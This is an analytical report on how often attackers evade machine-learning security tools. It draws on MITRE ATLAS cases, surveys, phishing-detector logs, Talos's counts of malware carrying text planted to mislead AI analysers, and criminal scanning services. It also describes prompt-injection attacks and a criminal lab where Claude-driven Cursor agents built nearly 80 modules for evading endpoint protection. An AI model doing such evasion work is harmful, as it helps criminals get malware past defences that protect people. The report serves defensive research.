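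Malware that contains planted text often would have passed scanning without it. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that in September 2026 four npm packages containing the worm got through npm's new scanning system, which holds each package for five to fifteen minutes while it runs automated checks. The malicious file was identical to one that security companies had identified in May, with the same digital fingerprint. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who found the packages, called matching a known fingerprint the easiest check in the industry. He attributed the miss to the failure to match it and did not mention planted text. If the attackers had added a comment about nuclear weapons to mislead a language model, observers would naturally have concluded that the comment had got the file past the scanner.

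## What incident databases and company surveys record

Individual reports show that people attack machine-learning security tools, but not how often. Public registers of AI incidents and surveys of companies seem better suited to measuring frequency because both produce numbers, though the numbers are small. MITRE ATLAS, a register of attacks on AI systems, held 68 cases in July 2026, eight of which involved machine-learning security tools. MITRE classes three of the eight as real incidents, and no one has shown that a malicious item got past the whole detector in any of those three.

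### What goes into a register

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Each case study names a target and an actor, breaks the attack into steps and is labelled "incident" or "exercise". MITRE (2024) describes the cases as real-world attacks or realistic red-team exercises, so a case labelled "exercise" is a demonstration. One good example is enough to illustrate a technique, so the editors have little reason to add more cases of the same attack, such as another spammer hiding text in an email.

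The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, collects published reports, mostly news articles. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group those about the same event under one incident number. The database covers harm from any kind of AI, including chatbots, cars and hiring software, so deliberate attacks make up only part of it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically, and it acknowledges that events in the press are probably only a subset of all AI incidents. Both registers depend on journalists, so they miss attacks too minor to make the news, such as a phishing page that gets past a filter for an hour.

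Smaller lists have the same limits. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes guidance on software security, says that its list of generative AI incidents is not exhaustive and mixes documented exploits with research findings, so some of its entries are not attacks by criminals.

### The ATLAS cases in July 2026

The counts below come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

| Target | Incidents | Demonstrations | Total |
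|---|---|---|---|
| Learned security tools | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Face and identity checks | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Other AI systems | 12 | 43 | 55 |
| All cases | 18 | 50 | 68 |

In the five demonstrations, researchers attacked Cylance's malware classifier, Proofpoint's email filter, a detector of spyware's network traffic, a detector of the domain names that malware generates automatically, and one of Kaspersky's malware models. Kaspersky's own team carried out the last attack. The team knew which features the model used but had no access to the model, and most of its altered malware files still evaded detection.

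Two of the three incidents are the mutated ransomware on VirusTotal, which may not have poisoned anything, and Skynet, whose planted text failed on every model that Check Point tried. In the third and clearest incident, Norton's researchers found phishing pages with altered logos in the logs of a commercial detector. The logos fooled the model that detects imitated brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.

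Two of the three entries on identity checks name victims. One is the Shanghai tax fraud. In the other, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He made fake driving licences from stolen personal details and photos of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig in the selfie required by the identity company ID.me. The face comparison was correct, since both pictures showed him, and the forged licence got him through. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The third entry, which names no victim, covers ProKYC, a tool that criminals can buy to fake documents and selfie videos.

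MITRE's "incident" label doesn't always mean malice. One of the 18 incidents is a 2020 leak at the face-recognition company Clearview AI, where the actors were security researchers who found a badly configured server. MITRE's "exercise" label can also cover demonstrations on live systems. In one, a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for an AI assistant, and 16 people installed and ran it within eight hours. MITRE lists this as an exercise because he used his access only to warn them.

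The count also depends on what qualifies as a learned security tool, though a generous definition would add only a handful of cases and leave the general picture unchanged. Some malicious files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face got past Picklescan, a scanner that looks for dangerous code, but these are excluded because Picklescan works from rules. EchoLeak, a demonstration against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, got past Microsoft's defences, including those against prompt injection. It is also excluded because its target was the assistant and the data it could reach, though a broader definition would include it.

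### Why the register grows

ATLAS opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021), and five of them involved learned security tools. In September 2025 it had 33, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and seven involved such tools. ATLAS added the next 35 cases in ten months, and only one of them, Skynet, involved a learned security tool. Most of the others concern chatbots and AI agents, which can read private data and run commands.

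That reflects the people who write the case studies more than any loss of interest in security tools among attackers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped add more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now publishes updates every month. The increase in cases is therefore at least partly due to more staff time and more interest in agents.

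Dates of entry are also a poor guide to trends. Norton's phishing pages date from 2022, but MITRE didn't add them until September 2025, so a chart of cases by year of entry would show that attack almost three years late.

The register also lacks attempts that were already public. By the end of July 2026, it included three attempts on learned security tools but had no case study on seven others: the two attacks on Gmail, FRUITSHELL, the fake npm plugin, the emails with hidden novels, the Hades packages and macOS.Gaslight. MITRE may have added some since, and it never promised a complete list. But because the register misses most of the published attempts, it can't be a good measure of the unpublished ones.

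### One event, several entries

Combining databases to fill the gaps produces duplicates. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016, has entries in ATLAS, the AI Incident Database and AVID.

The registers can also classify the same event differently. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish malware under the invented name. ATLAS lists researchers' demonstration of this as an exercise, while the AI Incident Database lists it as a numbered incident, so a count of incidents across both would include a demonstration as an attack.

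Repetition can also make a weak figure look well supported. The Shanghai fraudsters supposedly collected $77 million, but that is probably the face value of the invoices. The figure appears in ATLAS, in AVID and in the review by Raff and colleagues. ATLAS and the review cite the same *Wall Street Journal* article, so they do not independently confirm it.

### A keyword search from 2022

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. Two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Even if all eight were separate and relevant, they would make up 0.5% of the total.

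This fits the argument that real attackers seldom use the methods that researchers study, but the search is weak evidence for it. Reports in this database are typically news articles, and journalists write that criminals "tricked" or "got around" a system. A search for researchers' vocabulary will miss those articles, and it can also pick up irrelevant ones, such as stories about tax evasion. The 1,600 are reports rather than events, so a failure covered in 30 articles counts 30 times in the denominator.

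The result is also dated. Apruzzese and colleagues ran the search before ChatGPT came out and more than two years before FRUITSHELL appeared, and their search terms did not include prompt injection, which accounts for many of the demonstrations in ATLAS today.

### Eight "real-world" cases re-examined

Raff and colleagues asked whether well-known "real-world" attacks met that description. They counted an attack as real-world only if it happened outside academic research and the perpetrator meant harm. They started from the ATLAS case studies, dropped those with no other published source and those that "relied on human-only efforts", and added some prominent research papers. This gave them eight cases, five of which are in ATLAS.

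They checked each case against six possible objections. An attacker might have an easier way to reach the same goal, or might not reach it at all. Ordinary measures outside machine learning might largely prevent the attack. Academics might have tested only curated data, or attacked a real system without malice. A third party might have found the weakness and reported it to the owner, who fixed it.

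Raff and colleagues give no total, but their verdicts add up as follows:

- Six cases were research or responsible disclosure, including the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint.
- One, the Shanghai tax fraud, was malicious, but they think better identity checks, such as fingerprints or registration in person, would have prevented much of it.
- One drew no objection. Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results, and Raff and colleagues treat the planted evidence as a defender's use of poisoning.

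So none of the eight is a malicious attack on a learned security tool. Raff and colleagues also point out that the Proofpoint researchers beat only one part of the product's defences and left the rest working.

Their review excluded attacks that relied only on human effort. This removed Tay, and it would also remove most of what criminals would be expected to do if they choose the cheapest method that works, such as marking spam as "not spam" or blurring a logo by hand. Raff and colleagues write that they looked for real poisoning cases that needed little or partial knowledge of the model and found none. Bursztein had publicly described four large attempts to poison Gmail's filter in 2018, but in a practitioner's account of defending Gmail rather than a catalogue of attacks on AI.

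Raff and colleagues also treat non-malicious attacks as potentially dangerous, and they rate robust machine learning as one of the only workable defences for Cylance's product. That researchers found an attack first is little evidence of who will use it next.

### What companies say when asked

Surveys have an advantage over registers, which is that they include companies with nothing to report. The best-known ones from 2020 to 2022 mostly asked about something other than attacks, however. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise five:

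- Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies in 2020 about attacks on machine learning. Most participants did not know how to respond to them, and poisoning was their main worry.
- Boenisch and colleagues reported in 2021 that many developers had never thought about securing their models.
- Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps in 2021 and found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models.
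- Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022. Most lacked the understanding to secure a working system, and a third felt insecure about such attacks.
- Grosse and colleagues asked more than a hundred practitioners in 2022 about defences, and the general response was to ask why they should bother.

Raff and colleagues add that the 28 companies Kumar surveyed came from 11 industries and that only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust.

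This indifference is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Companies usually spend money on problems that hurt them, but they have to notice the problems first, and a developer who has never thought about securing a model probably doesn't keep the records that would reveal an attack on it. Companies' worries are also weak evidence of which attacks occur. Kumar's participants feared poisoning most, but Raff and colleagues could find no real case of it.

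Sample size is another limit. If a survey of 28 randomly chosen companies found no attacks on their models, the true share of companies attacked could still be as high as 10%, because at that rate a sample of 28 would contain no victim about 5% of the time. Kumar's sample was not random, so even that bound would be optimistic.

The best recent surveys cover security teams, who would have to notice an attack on a machine-learning security tool. Two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents reported that AI tools had misled their teams, but that figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate deception, so it doesn't show how many were attacked. Asking about the cause might not help much, because an analyst who sees a wrong verdict often can't tell what produced it.

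Surveys by companies that sell AI security need more careful reading. Many ask whether an organisation has had a security incident "involving AI", a phrase that covers many kinds of attack. The 18 incidents in ATLAS include thieves using stolen passwords to run up bills on other people's language models, malware in a package that supports the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a tool that connected AI agents to an email service and copied users' messages to the tool's author. A company hit by any of these attacks could truthfully answer yes, though none of them involved deceiving a security tool. If the yes answers followed the same mix as ATLAS, only one in six would involve deceiving a security tool.

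### Which way the errors run

Some errors make attacks look rarer than they are. A victim who never notices that a filter missed a malicious email reports nothing, and a company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Companies that do share a case often withhold the details. The ATLAS entry on the phishing pages lists its target as a "Commercial ML Phishing Webpage Detector", and the two entries on Microsoft's internal tests cite no published source.

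Security companies do, however, have a reason to publicize certain attacks, because new findings bring them customers and press coverage. After MITRE accepted its case study, a demonstration involving poorly protected AI models, the security software company Trend Micro advertised the contribution as "both rare and highly impactful", noting that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Security companies also reported all three ATLAS incidents involving learned security tools, and in two of them the attempt had failed against the reporter's own system or tests. A company has much less reason to publish another example of a known trick, or an attack that beat its own product.

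The 5 to 3 ratio of demonstrations to incidents does not measure whether researchers or criminals attack more, because researchers build careers by publishing successful attacks, while criminals lose money when theirs become known.

### Do few reports mean few attacks?

In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The incident registers show nothing close to that share. Successful evasion can go unreported, so a lack of reports doesn't show that such attacks are rare. For attacks that are likely to become public, however, a lack of reports is some evidence that they are rare.

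If each of *N* independent attacks has a chance *q* of leading to a public report, the chance of seeing no report is about e^(−*Nq*). The comparison here is between a world with 1,000 attacks a year and one with only 10, using invented values of *q*.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | No reports if there are 1,000 attacks | No reports if there are 10 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
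| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | 90% |

A year without reports favours the quiet world by less than three to one in the first row and by about 20,000 to one in the second. Nobody has measured the number that determines whether an empty register is weak or decisive evidence.

An attack is recorded only if somebody notices it, recognises it as manipulation and publishes it, so *q* is the product of those three chances. If each step happens one time in ten, *q* is 1 in 1,000. Gartner's forecast fails even at that rate, because companies investigate break-ins constantly, and investigators would have met such methods every week if nearly a third of break-ins had involved them.

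For planted text, *q* is probably much higher. The text stays readable in the file, VirusTotal keeps the files, and a security company can search years of them at once, which is how Talos traced copies of FRUITSHELL's comment. Security companies also want to publish what they find. The number of known attempts of this kind may be too low, but is unlikely to be off by a factor of a thousand.

Malware altered by an optimisation algorithm falls somewhere in between. Nobody reports it on the day it gets through, but a ransomware gang announces itself when it demands payment, and investigators can then recover the file. They usually want to know how the gang got in and what it took, and few would test why a classifier gave the file a low score. A spy's file may go undiscovered for years.

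Phishing pages often disappear within hours, and usually only the detector's operator has the screenshots. Norton's researchers found the altered logos because they could search their own logs. Poisoning is even harder for outsiders to detect, because the false reports are mixed in with millions of honest ones. Only a few large operators, such as Google, could recognise such a campaign.

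## What operators see in their own traffic

Unlike public registers, the logs of companies that run machine-learning security tools cover everything the tools examined, so the companies can search them for attacks that nobody reported. In the most detailed published search, researchers reviewed about 4,600 verdicts from a phishing detector and found 100 pages that someone may have altered to confuse it. The alterations were simple, such as a blurred or cropped logo. Security companies published further counts in 2026 from telemetry, the data that their products send back, but most of those counts concern criminals who use AI or exploit its popularity, not attacks on defenders' models.

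### Phishing pages that a detector could not judge

Apruzzese and colleagues studied the July 2022 logs of the commercial detector that judges screenshots of web pages, looking only at the 40 domains that phishers targeted most often that month. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as "uncertain", which left the decision to a human analyst.

Two of the researchers independently judged whether each of these screenshots could be an adversarial example, and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped when they had found 100 such pages, after going through about 4,600, or half of the total. The detector had trouble with the discarded pages only because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo or a changing background like Netflix's.

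They then examined the 100 pages closely and counted the tactics on them.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo image | 13 |
| Different logo image | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or a grid of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

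The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics, such as the six that had neither a logo nor a company name. Most of the common tactics interfere with optical character recognition, the software that reads text in pictures. A detector that can't read the company's name has more trouble identifying which company the page imitates. Phishers had used tricks like these for decades, so using them doesn't show that the phishers knew they were facing a machine-learning model.

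The researchers concluded that phishers do try to evade such detectors, with some success, and that their methods have little in common with algorithmic adversarial examples. They reasoned that a phisher who can succeed with an image editor has little reason to spend effort on an optimisation algorithm. They could not be certain which method phishers used, because an algorithm can also produce a blur or a stretched logo, and the finished page doesn't show how it was made. They wrote that the only way to be sure was to ask the phisher, though digital forensics might one day help.

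Inspecting pages by eye is also more likely to catch crude alterations than subtle ones. If someone changed a logo's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, the page would look like ordinary phishing, and the detector's uncertainty would be the only hint of the change.

The choice of pages is a bigger limitation. The 9,174 pages are all ones the detector rated "uncertain". They exclude pages it confidently passed, where the most successful disguises would be, and pages it confidently blocked, where the failures would be. The table therefore shows which tactics made the detector uncertain, but not which worked best. It is least informative about algorithmic attacks, which aim to push a score well past the threshold.

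If the unread half of the uncertain pages resembled the other half, the full set contained about 200 possible evasions. That is at most one in a thousand of the inputs the detector analysed that month, and it excludes any evasions the detector confidently let through.

The pages are good evidence that phishers tried to evade the detector, but weaker evidence that their attempts had an effect. Nobody tested the same pages with their logos restored, so the detector might have been uncertain about them anyway. Sending a page to an analyst could still help the phisher, because the page stays accessible while the analyst decides.

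Changing a phishing page to evade a detector can also make people more likely to recognise it as phishing. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this with 470 participants, who each judged screenshots of seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. Half the participants saw only ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four from the July 2022 set. People recognised the July 2022 pages as phishing more often than the ordinary ones. Of the researchers' four alterations, added typing errors were easier to notice, while the other three deceived people about as often as unaltered pages did.

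Phishers who blur a logo may therefore lose victims, just as the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model loses sales by misspelling a product's name. How many they lose is unclear. Only 28 of the 100 pages imitated any of the study's 15 brands, and those 28 covered only 8 of the brands. The ordinary phishing pages came from a dataset released in 2018, so some of the difference may come from the choice of brands or the pages' age. Participants also knew they were looking for phishing, which probably made them better at spotting it than in daily life.

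Yuan and colleagues describe the uncertain pages as more than 9,000 "false negatives", meaning malicious pages that the detector passed. That overstates the original result, because the detector had sent those pages to analysts, and most of the ones the researchers read showed no sign of deliberate evasion.

### Facebook's four layers

On a large platform, an attack may fail before any model examines its content. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe the company's spam defences as they stood in 2022. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link has to get past four layers:

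1. *Automation.* The system checks whether a script or bot is behind the action. This applies to visitors who are not logged in as well as to users, and it stops anyone who sends large numbers of test posts in a short time.
2. *Access.* Posting requires an account, so the system checks whether the poster obtained permission legitimately. This layer looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens.
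3. *Activity.* The system compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users, including whom it interacts with, what mix of actions it performs and how fast it performs them.
4. *Application.* Models examine the content itself for things that Facebook prohibits, such as nudity, hate speech or gun sales.

Most research on fooling content classifiers concerns the application layer. Facebook expects the earlier layers to stop most organised abuse, leaving mostly small-scale abuse from real users. It can accept that the activity layer will miss the rare spammer who carefully imitates a normal user, and the application layer may still catch the post.

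A blocked spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible. Each layer may combine several kinds of model with hand-written rules, and the layers share information. For example, an account that the access layer flags as slightly suspicious may get a lower posting rate limit. A separate component then chooses the response, which may be to ban the user, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) or take no action yet. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

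As a simplified example, suppose a spammer must get past four layers, and only one of five possible disguises works against each. If the spammer learns which layer blocked each post, they can solve the layers one at a time and need at most 17 posts. If they learn only that the post failed, they may have to try all 625 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), and they could lose an account on many of those posts.

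The layers also limit what Facebook can log. If the automation layer stops a bot, the picture it was trying to post may never reach the nudity model, and nobody learns whether the spammer had altered it to fool that model. A count of adversarial examples at the application layer would miss these attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how much abuse each layer stops.

### Talos's 84 samples

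The largest published count of planted text comes from Cisco Talos, whose researchers search with CAIRN, a toolkit they released in September 2026. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the toolkit works only from metadata, such as the text strings extracted from a file, its behaviour in a sandbox and the labels that antivirus engines gave it, so the researchers don't need to download or run the file. Up to 24 filters pick out candidates. One looks for sentences addressed to AI analysis tools, and others look for malware that itself uses AI, for example by searching for the web addresses of model providers.

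Talos used this approach to identify 84 samples of AI-analysis evasion from January 2025 to July 2026, an average of four or five a month. Fetterman groups them into four families: FRUITSHELL (the script with the comment about prime numbers), PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

The real number of files with planted text is certainly higher. Skynet, the Hades packages and macOS.Gaslight are not among the four families, and Talos tracks ROZESHELL, which reuses FRUITSHELL's comment, under its own name. The filters also find only text that matches their patterns. Planted text has to be readable, but defenders still need to know what to search for. A search for sentences addressed to AI would miss the romance novel that phishers hid in an email, because the novel contains none.

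However, the 84 samples may come from far fewer attackers, since one person can produce many versions of a file. Some may also never have been used against anyone. The count shows that the tactic exists and has spread to several families, but not how many organisations received such a file or how often a language model examined one.

### Malware with an AI connection

Two other security companies counted files or cases among their own customers, which comes closer to measuring attacks. But they counted anything connected with AI, and only a small part of what they found is relevant to attacks on security tools that use machine learning.

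Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected them from VirusTotal, published research and its own analysis service. It included any sample with some AI connection, even an ordinary cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename. It then searched its customers' data for the same files. Between December 2024 and June 2025, 12 of them (3%) appeared on computers running its endpoint protection. Between 15 and 20 appeared in a separate dataset of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent for analysis.

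Most of the rest came from researchers demonstrating a technique or from companies testing their defences, and some were conventional malware with an AI label. Signs of research code included ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money, programs that attacked only the computer they ran on, and files from folders with names such as "research". Similar checks could also help separate incidents from demonstrations among files with planted text.

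Conventional detection methods triggered alerts on all 12 samples. These methods included running the file in a sandbox, watching its behaviour, noticing an unusual digital signature and measuring entropy (how random a file's contents look; high entropy is a sign of packing or encryption). Unit 42 concludes that the AI component, meaning AI that helped to write or deliver the malware, does not evade detection. The conclusion does not cover text written to mislead a model.

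Two of the five malware families found on customers' computers did act against the defences there, in ways that don't require any knowledge of machine learning:

- *FunkSec*, a ransomware program, tries to switch off Microsoft's built-in antivirus software. Unit 42 mentions seven versions in its text, but its list of files contains eight, the number needed to reach 12.
- *Recipe Lister*, a fake recipe application, had a valid digital signature, which at first kept static analysis from flagging it. The endpoint software became suspicious because the signer was rare among the customer's programs and the file's entropy was close to the maximum. A sandbox verdict then confirmed that it was malicious. The file reached more than 50 organisations and produced over 9,600 alerts, and Unit 42 reports that it never ran successfully on a protected computer.

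These cases fit the prediction that attackers disable a tool or exploit a simple trust signal when that is easier than deceiving a model. They can't show whether planted text has become common, because the data end in June 2025, when Skynet had only just appeared. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files. Repacking malware for each victim changes its digital fingerprint, so the search would miss those copies, and the count of 12 is a minimum.

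Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* counts cases instead of files. It reviews work from July 2025 to June 2026 by the analysts who monitor customers' systems and respond to attacks. They had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, and a case-by-case review confirmed 34. Another 25 involved harmless AI programming tools that had set off behavioural detection, and the remaining 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. Sophos added four cases from its analysts' other investigations, for a total of 38.

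Sophos classes 35 of the 38 as "malicious targeting of AI". Of these, 30 involved fake AI software, and 26 used the name of Anthropic's Claude, typically to persuade people to install malware. The category also includes attacks on the supply of AI software, such as a poisoned package. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) lists attacks on models, including adversarial examples, as a separate type within the category, but none of the cases described in the review is of that type.

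The review contains one relevant case of evasion, in which an attacker used an AI coding assistant to develop malware intended to get past endpoint protection. Another intrusion began on a device that Sophos was not monitoring, and behavioural detection flagged the attacker's tool when it reached a monitored one. Nothing indicates that the attacker chose the first device because it was unmonitored, but the case shows why attackers benefit from avoiding a detector.

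The 25 false alarms also matter for detection because AI coding tools run commands and download software much as an intruder does. Stricter behavioural detection will therefore probably stop more legitimate work.

### Why telemetry undercounts success

Operators can use telemetry to establish a minimum number of attempts, compare that number with everything the tool examined in the same period, and see which tactics are common among the recognised attempts. Telemetry is much less useful for counting successful attacks, because a successful evasion is logged as harmless.

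Trends in a detector's log can mislead because the log records only the attacks the detector recognises. Suppose that phishers send 1,000 disguised pages a month, and a detector recognises 800 and misses 200. The phishers then improve the disguise, and the next month the detector recognises only 400 of 1,000. Recorded attacks have halved, but the number that got through has tripled. A fall in recorded attacks is evidence of fewer attacks only if the detector has not become worse at recognising them.

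Operators are also more likely to notice clumsy attempts, such as the thousands of lines of notices to AI that Cloudflare found in one script. Some attackers, including a criminal lab that Sophos discovered, test their malware against security products before using it. The failures then happen on the attacker's own machines, where the defender usually can't record them.

Large systems discard almost everything they record. Sophos reports that in one two-week period, successive stages of rules, models and filtering reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, about one for every 145 million events. An analyst who reads only the alerts will miss any attack that those stages discarded.

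Rechecking everything that passed is impractical because successful attacks are so rare. If one item in a million is a successful evasion, and a second detector wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, the operator gets about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. Sophos makes the same point about intrusion detection in general, citing Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy.

Operators discover some misses later, when a victim complains or an updated detector flags an old file, but that alone doesn't show that anyone manipulated the tool. Similarly, Sophos expects that more attackers use AI than any security company can prove, because AI assistance often leaves no trace in telemetry.

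Randomly checking items that passed, as Raff and colleagues recommend, would at least give an upper limit on the number of misses. Suppose the phishing detector confidently passed 300,000 pages in July 2022. If a random sample of 300 contained no phishing, there could still be up to 3,000 missed pages, far more than the estimated 200 evasions among the uncertain ones. To lower the limit to 200, the operators would have had to check about 4,500 pages and find no phishing. That is nearly as many pages as the researchers read to find their 100.

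## What attackers buy and build

Court records, seized services and recovered tools show some of the private testing that operators' logs usually miss. They are good evidence of what criminals will spend money and time on, but weaker evidence of how well the purchases work, because prosecutors don't have to find out whether an attack would have failed without those purchases.

### Disguise and private scanning

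Malware authors can buy services that disguise their programs and test whether the disguise works. *Crypting* uses software to scramble or wrap a malicious program so that it is harder to detect. A *counter-antivirus service* scans the result with many antivirus products and reports which ones flag it. If too many do, the customer crypts the file differently and scans it again.

Criminal services sell scans much like VirusTotal's but promise not to share the files with vendors. Police seized one such service, AVCheck, in 2025, and heise's *Operation Endgame* describes it as a dark counterpart to VirusTotal.

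Crypting is now sold by subscription too. ESET's *EDR killers explained* names two commercial packers, VX Crypt and HeartCrypt, that keep repacking a customer's program so that a signature taken from one copy won't match the next. Allodi and colleagues treated disguise as a negligible running cost. It can be negligible partly because a specialist does the difficult work once and sells it to many customers, much like the dealers in accounts and internet addresses whom Bursztein described.

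### Scan4You

Scan4You, the best-documented scanning service, opened in 2009 and went offline in May 2017, after the FBI arrested two men who ran it. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, it checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines and charged 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000. Lowd and Meek's attack on an email filter took about 25,000 test messages. That many scans would have cost $7.50 at the monthly plan's lowest rate of 0.03 cents each. Files and emails are different problems, but the price suggests that anyone willing to use a criminal service could query a detector for almost nothing.

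The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* reports that Scan4You had "at least thousands" of users. One tested malware that thieves then used to take about 40 million card numbers and 70 million other personal records from stores across the United States, costing one retailer about $292 million. Another used the service while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. The developer connected Scan4You directly to the Citadel toolkit, so scanning became a routine step in making the malware.

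Scan4You earned little, about $15,000 a month in 2013 by Trend Micro's estimate and perhaps two or three times as much later. The 2013 figure equals 500 monthly subscriptions, so many users probably bought single scans, came only occasionally, or used one of the smaller services that resold Scan4You's scans. The work was also tedious, because someone had to keep around 40 antivirus products up to date on virtual machines (simulated computers) and stop them from reporting back to their makers. Trend Micro thinks that some scanning services began as a gang's own tool and only later opened to paying customers. Scan4You's operators also had ties to pharmaceutical spam, banking malware and the sale of stolen card details, so they didn't depend on scanning for a living.

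In May 2018 a Virginia jury convicted Ruslans Bondars of two conspiracy charges and one of computer intrusion for operating a counter antivirus service, which customers used to test malware. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*, and the judge gave him 14. The court found a loss of $20.5 billion, more than 100,000 times what the service would have earned in a year based on Trend Micro's 2013 estimate. The trial showed that customers did great damage with malware they had tested, but the loss figure doesn't measure how much the testing contributed. Nobody ran the same attacks with untested malware, and some of them would presumably have succeeded anyway.

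Scan4You also broke its promise of secrecy, apparently without telling its customers. In 2012 Trend Micro's researchers noticed that, minutes before one gang started using new malicious web pages, someone in Latvia asked Trend Micro's reputation service whether it already blocked them. The requests came from Scan4You, which could run an antivirus engine on a machine cut off from the vendor. But Trend Micro kept its list of bad addresses on its own servers, so checking an address meant asking the company. Trend Micro logged these requests for years and shared its findings with the FBI from 2014.

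Testing an attack against a modern detector while it is connected to the vendor's servers covers more of the system but lets the vendor see the attack in advance. Testing offline keeps the attack private but leaves out any verdict the servers would have added, so a clean result is less reliable.

After the arrests, Trend Micro expected customers to move to VirusCheckMate, the main surviving competitor, but the number of web addresses that VirusCheckMate checked stayed roughly flat in May and June 2017. Trend Micro concluded that most customers had stopped using such services. I think this conclusion is too strong, because the data cover only two months and only show address checks. A customer who moved to a private scanner, or to a service that never contacted Trend Micro, would look the same as one who stopped.

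### AVCheck

Demand for scanning continued. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities shut down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the world's largest services of its kind. They also took down two related crypting sites, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru, so the business covered both disguising malware and testing whether antivirus software detected it.

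The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* reports that investigators seized four domains and a server. They had first made undercover purchases to confirm that the services were built for crime, and had traced email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups. SecurityWeek reports that the authorities also obtained the service's database. The Dutch police put up a fake login page to warn users, and said that suspects in Operation Endgame, the wider campaign against malware suppliers, commonly used services such as AVCheck.

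Neither the Justice Department nor the Dutch police gave AVCheck's prices or number of customers, so the case can't show whether scanning has become cheaper or more popular since Scan4You. The evidence comes from an affidavit and police statements, not from a trial like Bondars'. Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in January 2026 on suspicion of running AVCheck, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026). SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* adds that he had left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the seizure and that police also suspect two companies linked to him.

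### A test lab run with AI agents

Some attackers build their own testing systems. In May 2026 Sophos noticed that an unfamiliar computer registered under a customer's account was setting off alerts about malicious files in a folder called "test". Whoever ran the computer had installed Sophos' product to practise against it, and the product was sending alerts about those tests to Sophos, much as Scan4You had sent Trend Micro information about its customers.

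Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes four virtual machines that an attacker had set up, based on what Sophos' analysts recovered. One ran Sophos' endpoint protection and another ran CrowdStrike's. A third had no EDR software and served as a control, which helps distinguish a file that a product blocked from one that didn't work. The fourth was a server for controlling compromised computers.

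Sophos says the attacker also tested against Microsoft's Windows Defender. The foreword to its later report on AI security describes a separate machine for each of the three products, but the case study doesn't list one for Defender. The attacker may have run those tests on the control machine, since its version of Windows comes with Microsoft's antivirus software, but Sophos doesn't explain the difference.

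About a dozen AI agents did much of the work through Cursor, a commercial programming tool. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. The agents read articles from SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks for its clients, and worked through each in the same way:

1. They extracted the techniques that the article described.
2. They identified the steps and tools needed to reproduce each technique.
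3. They prepared the test machines and ran it.
4. They reported the result, and saved changes to the code so that the next attempt could build on them.

The central program wrapped a malicious file in layers of disguise and produced a new version for each technique. The attacker used it to build nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. People still reviewed the results and decided what to try next, and the files contained no AI. Sophos estimates that the agents reduced weeks of work to days.

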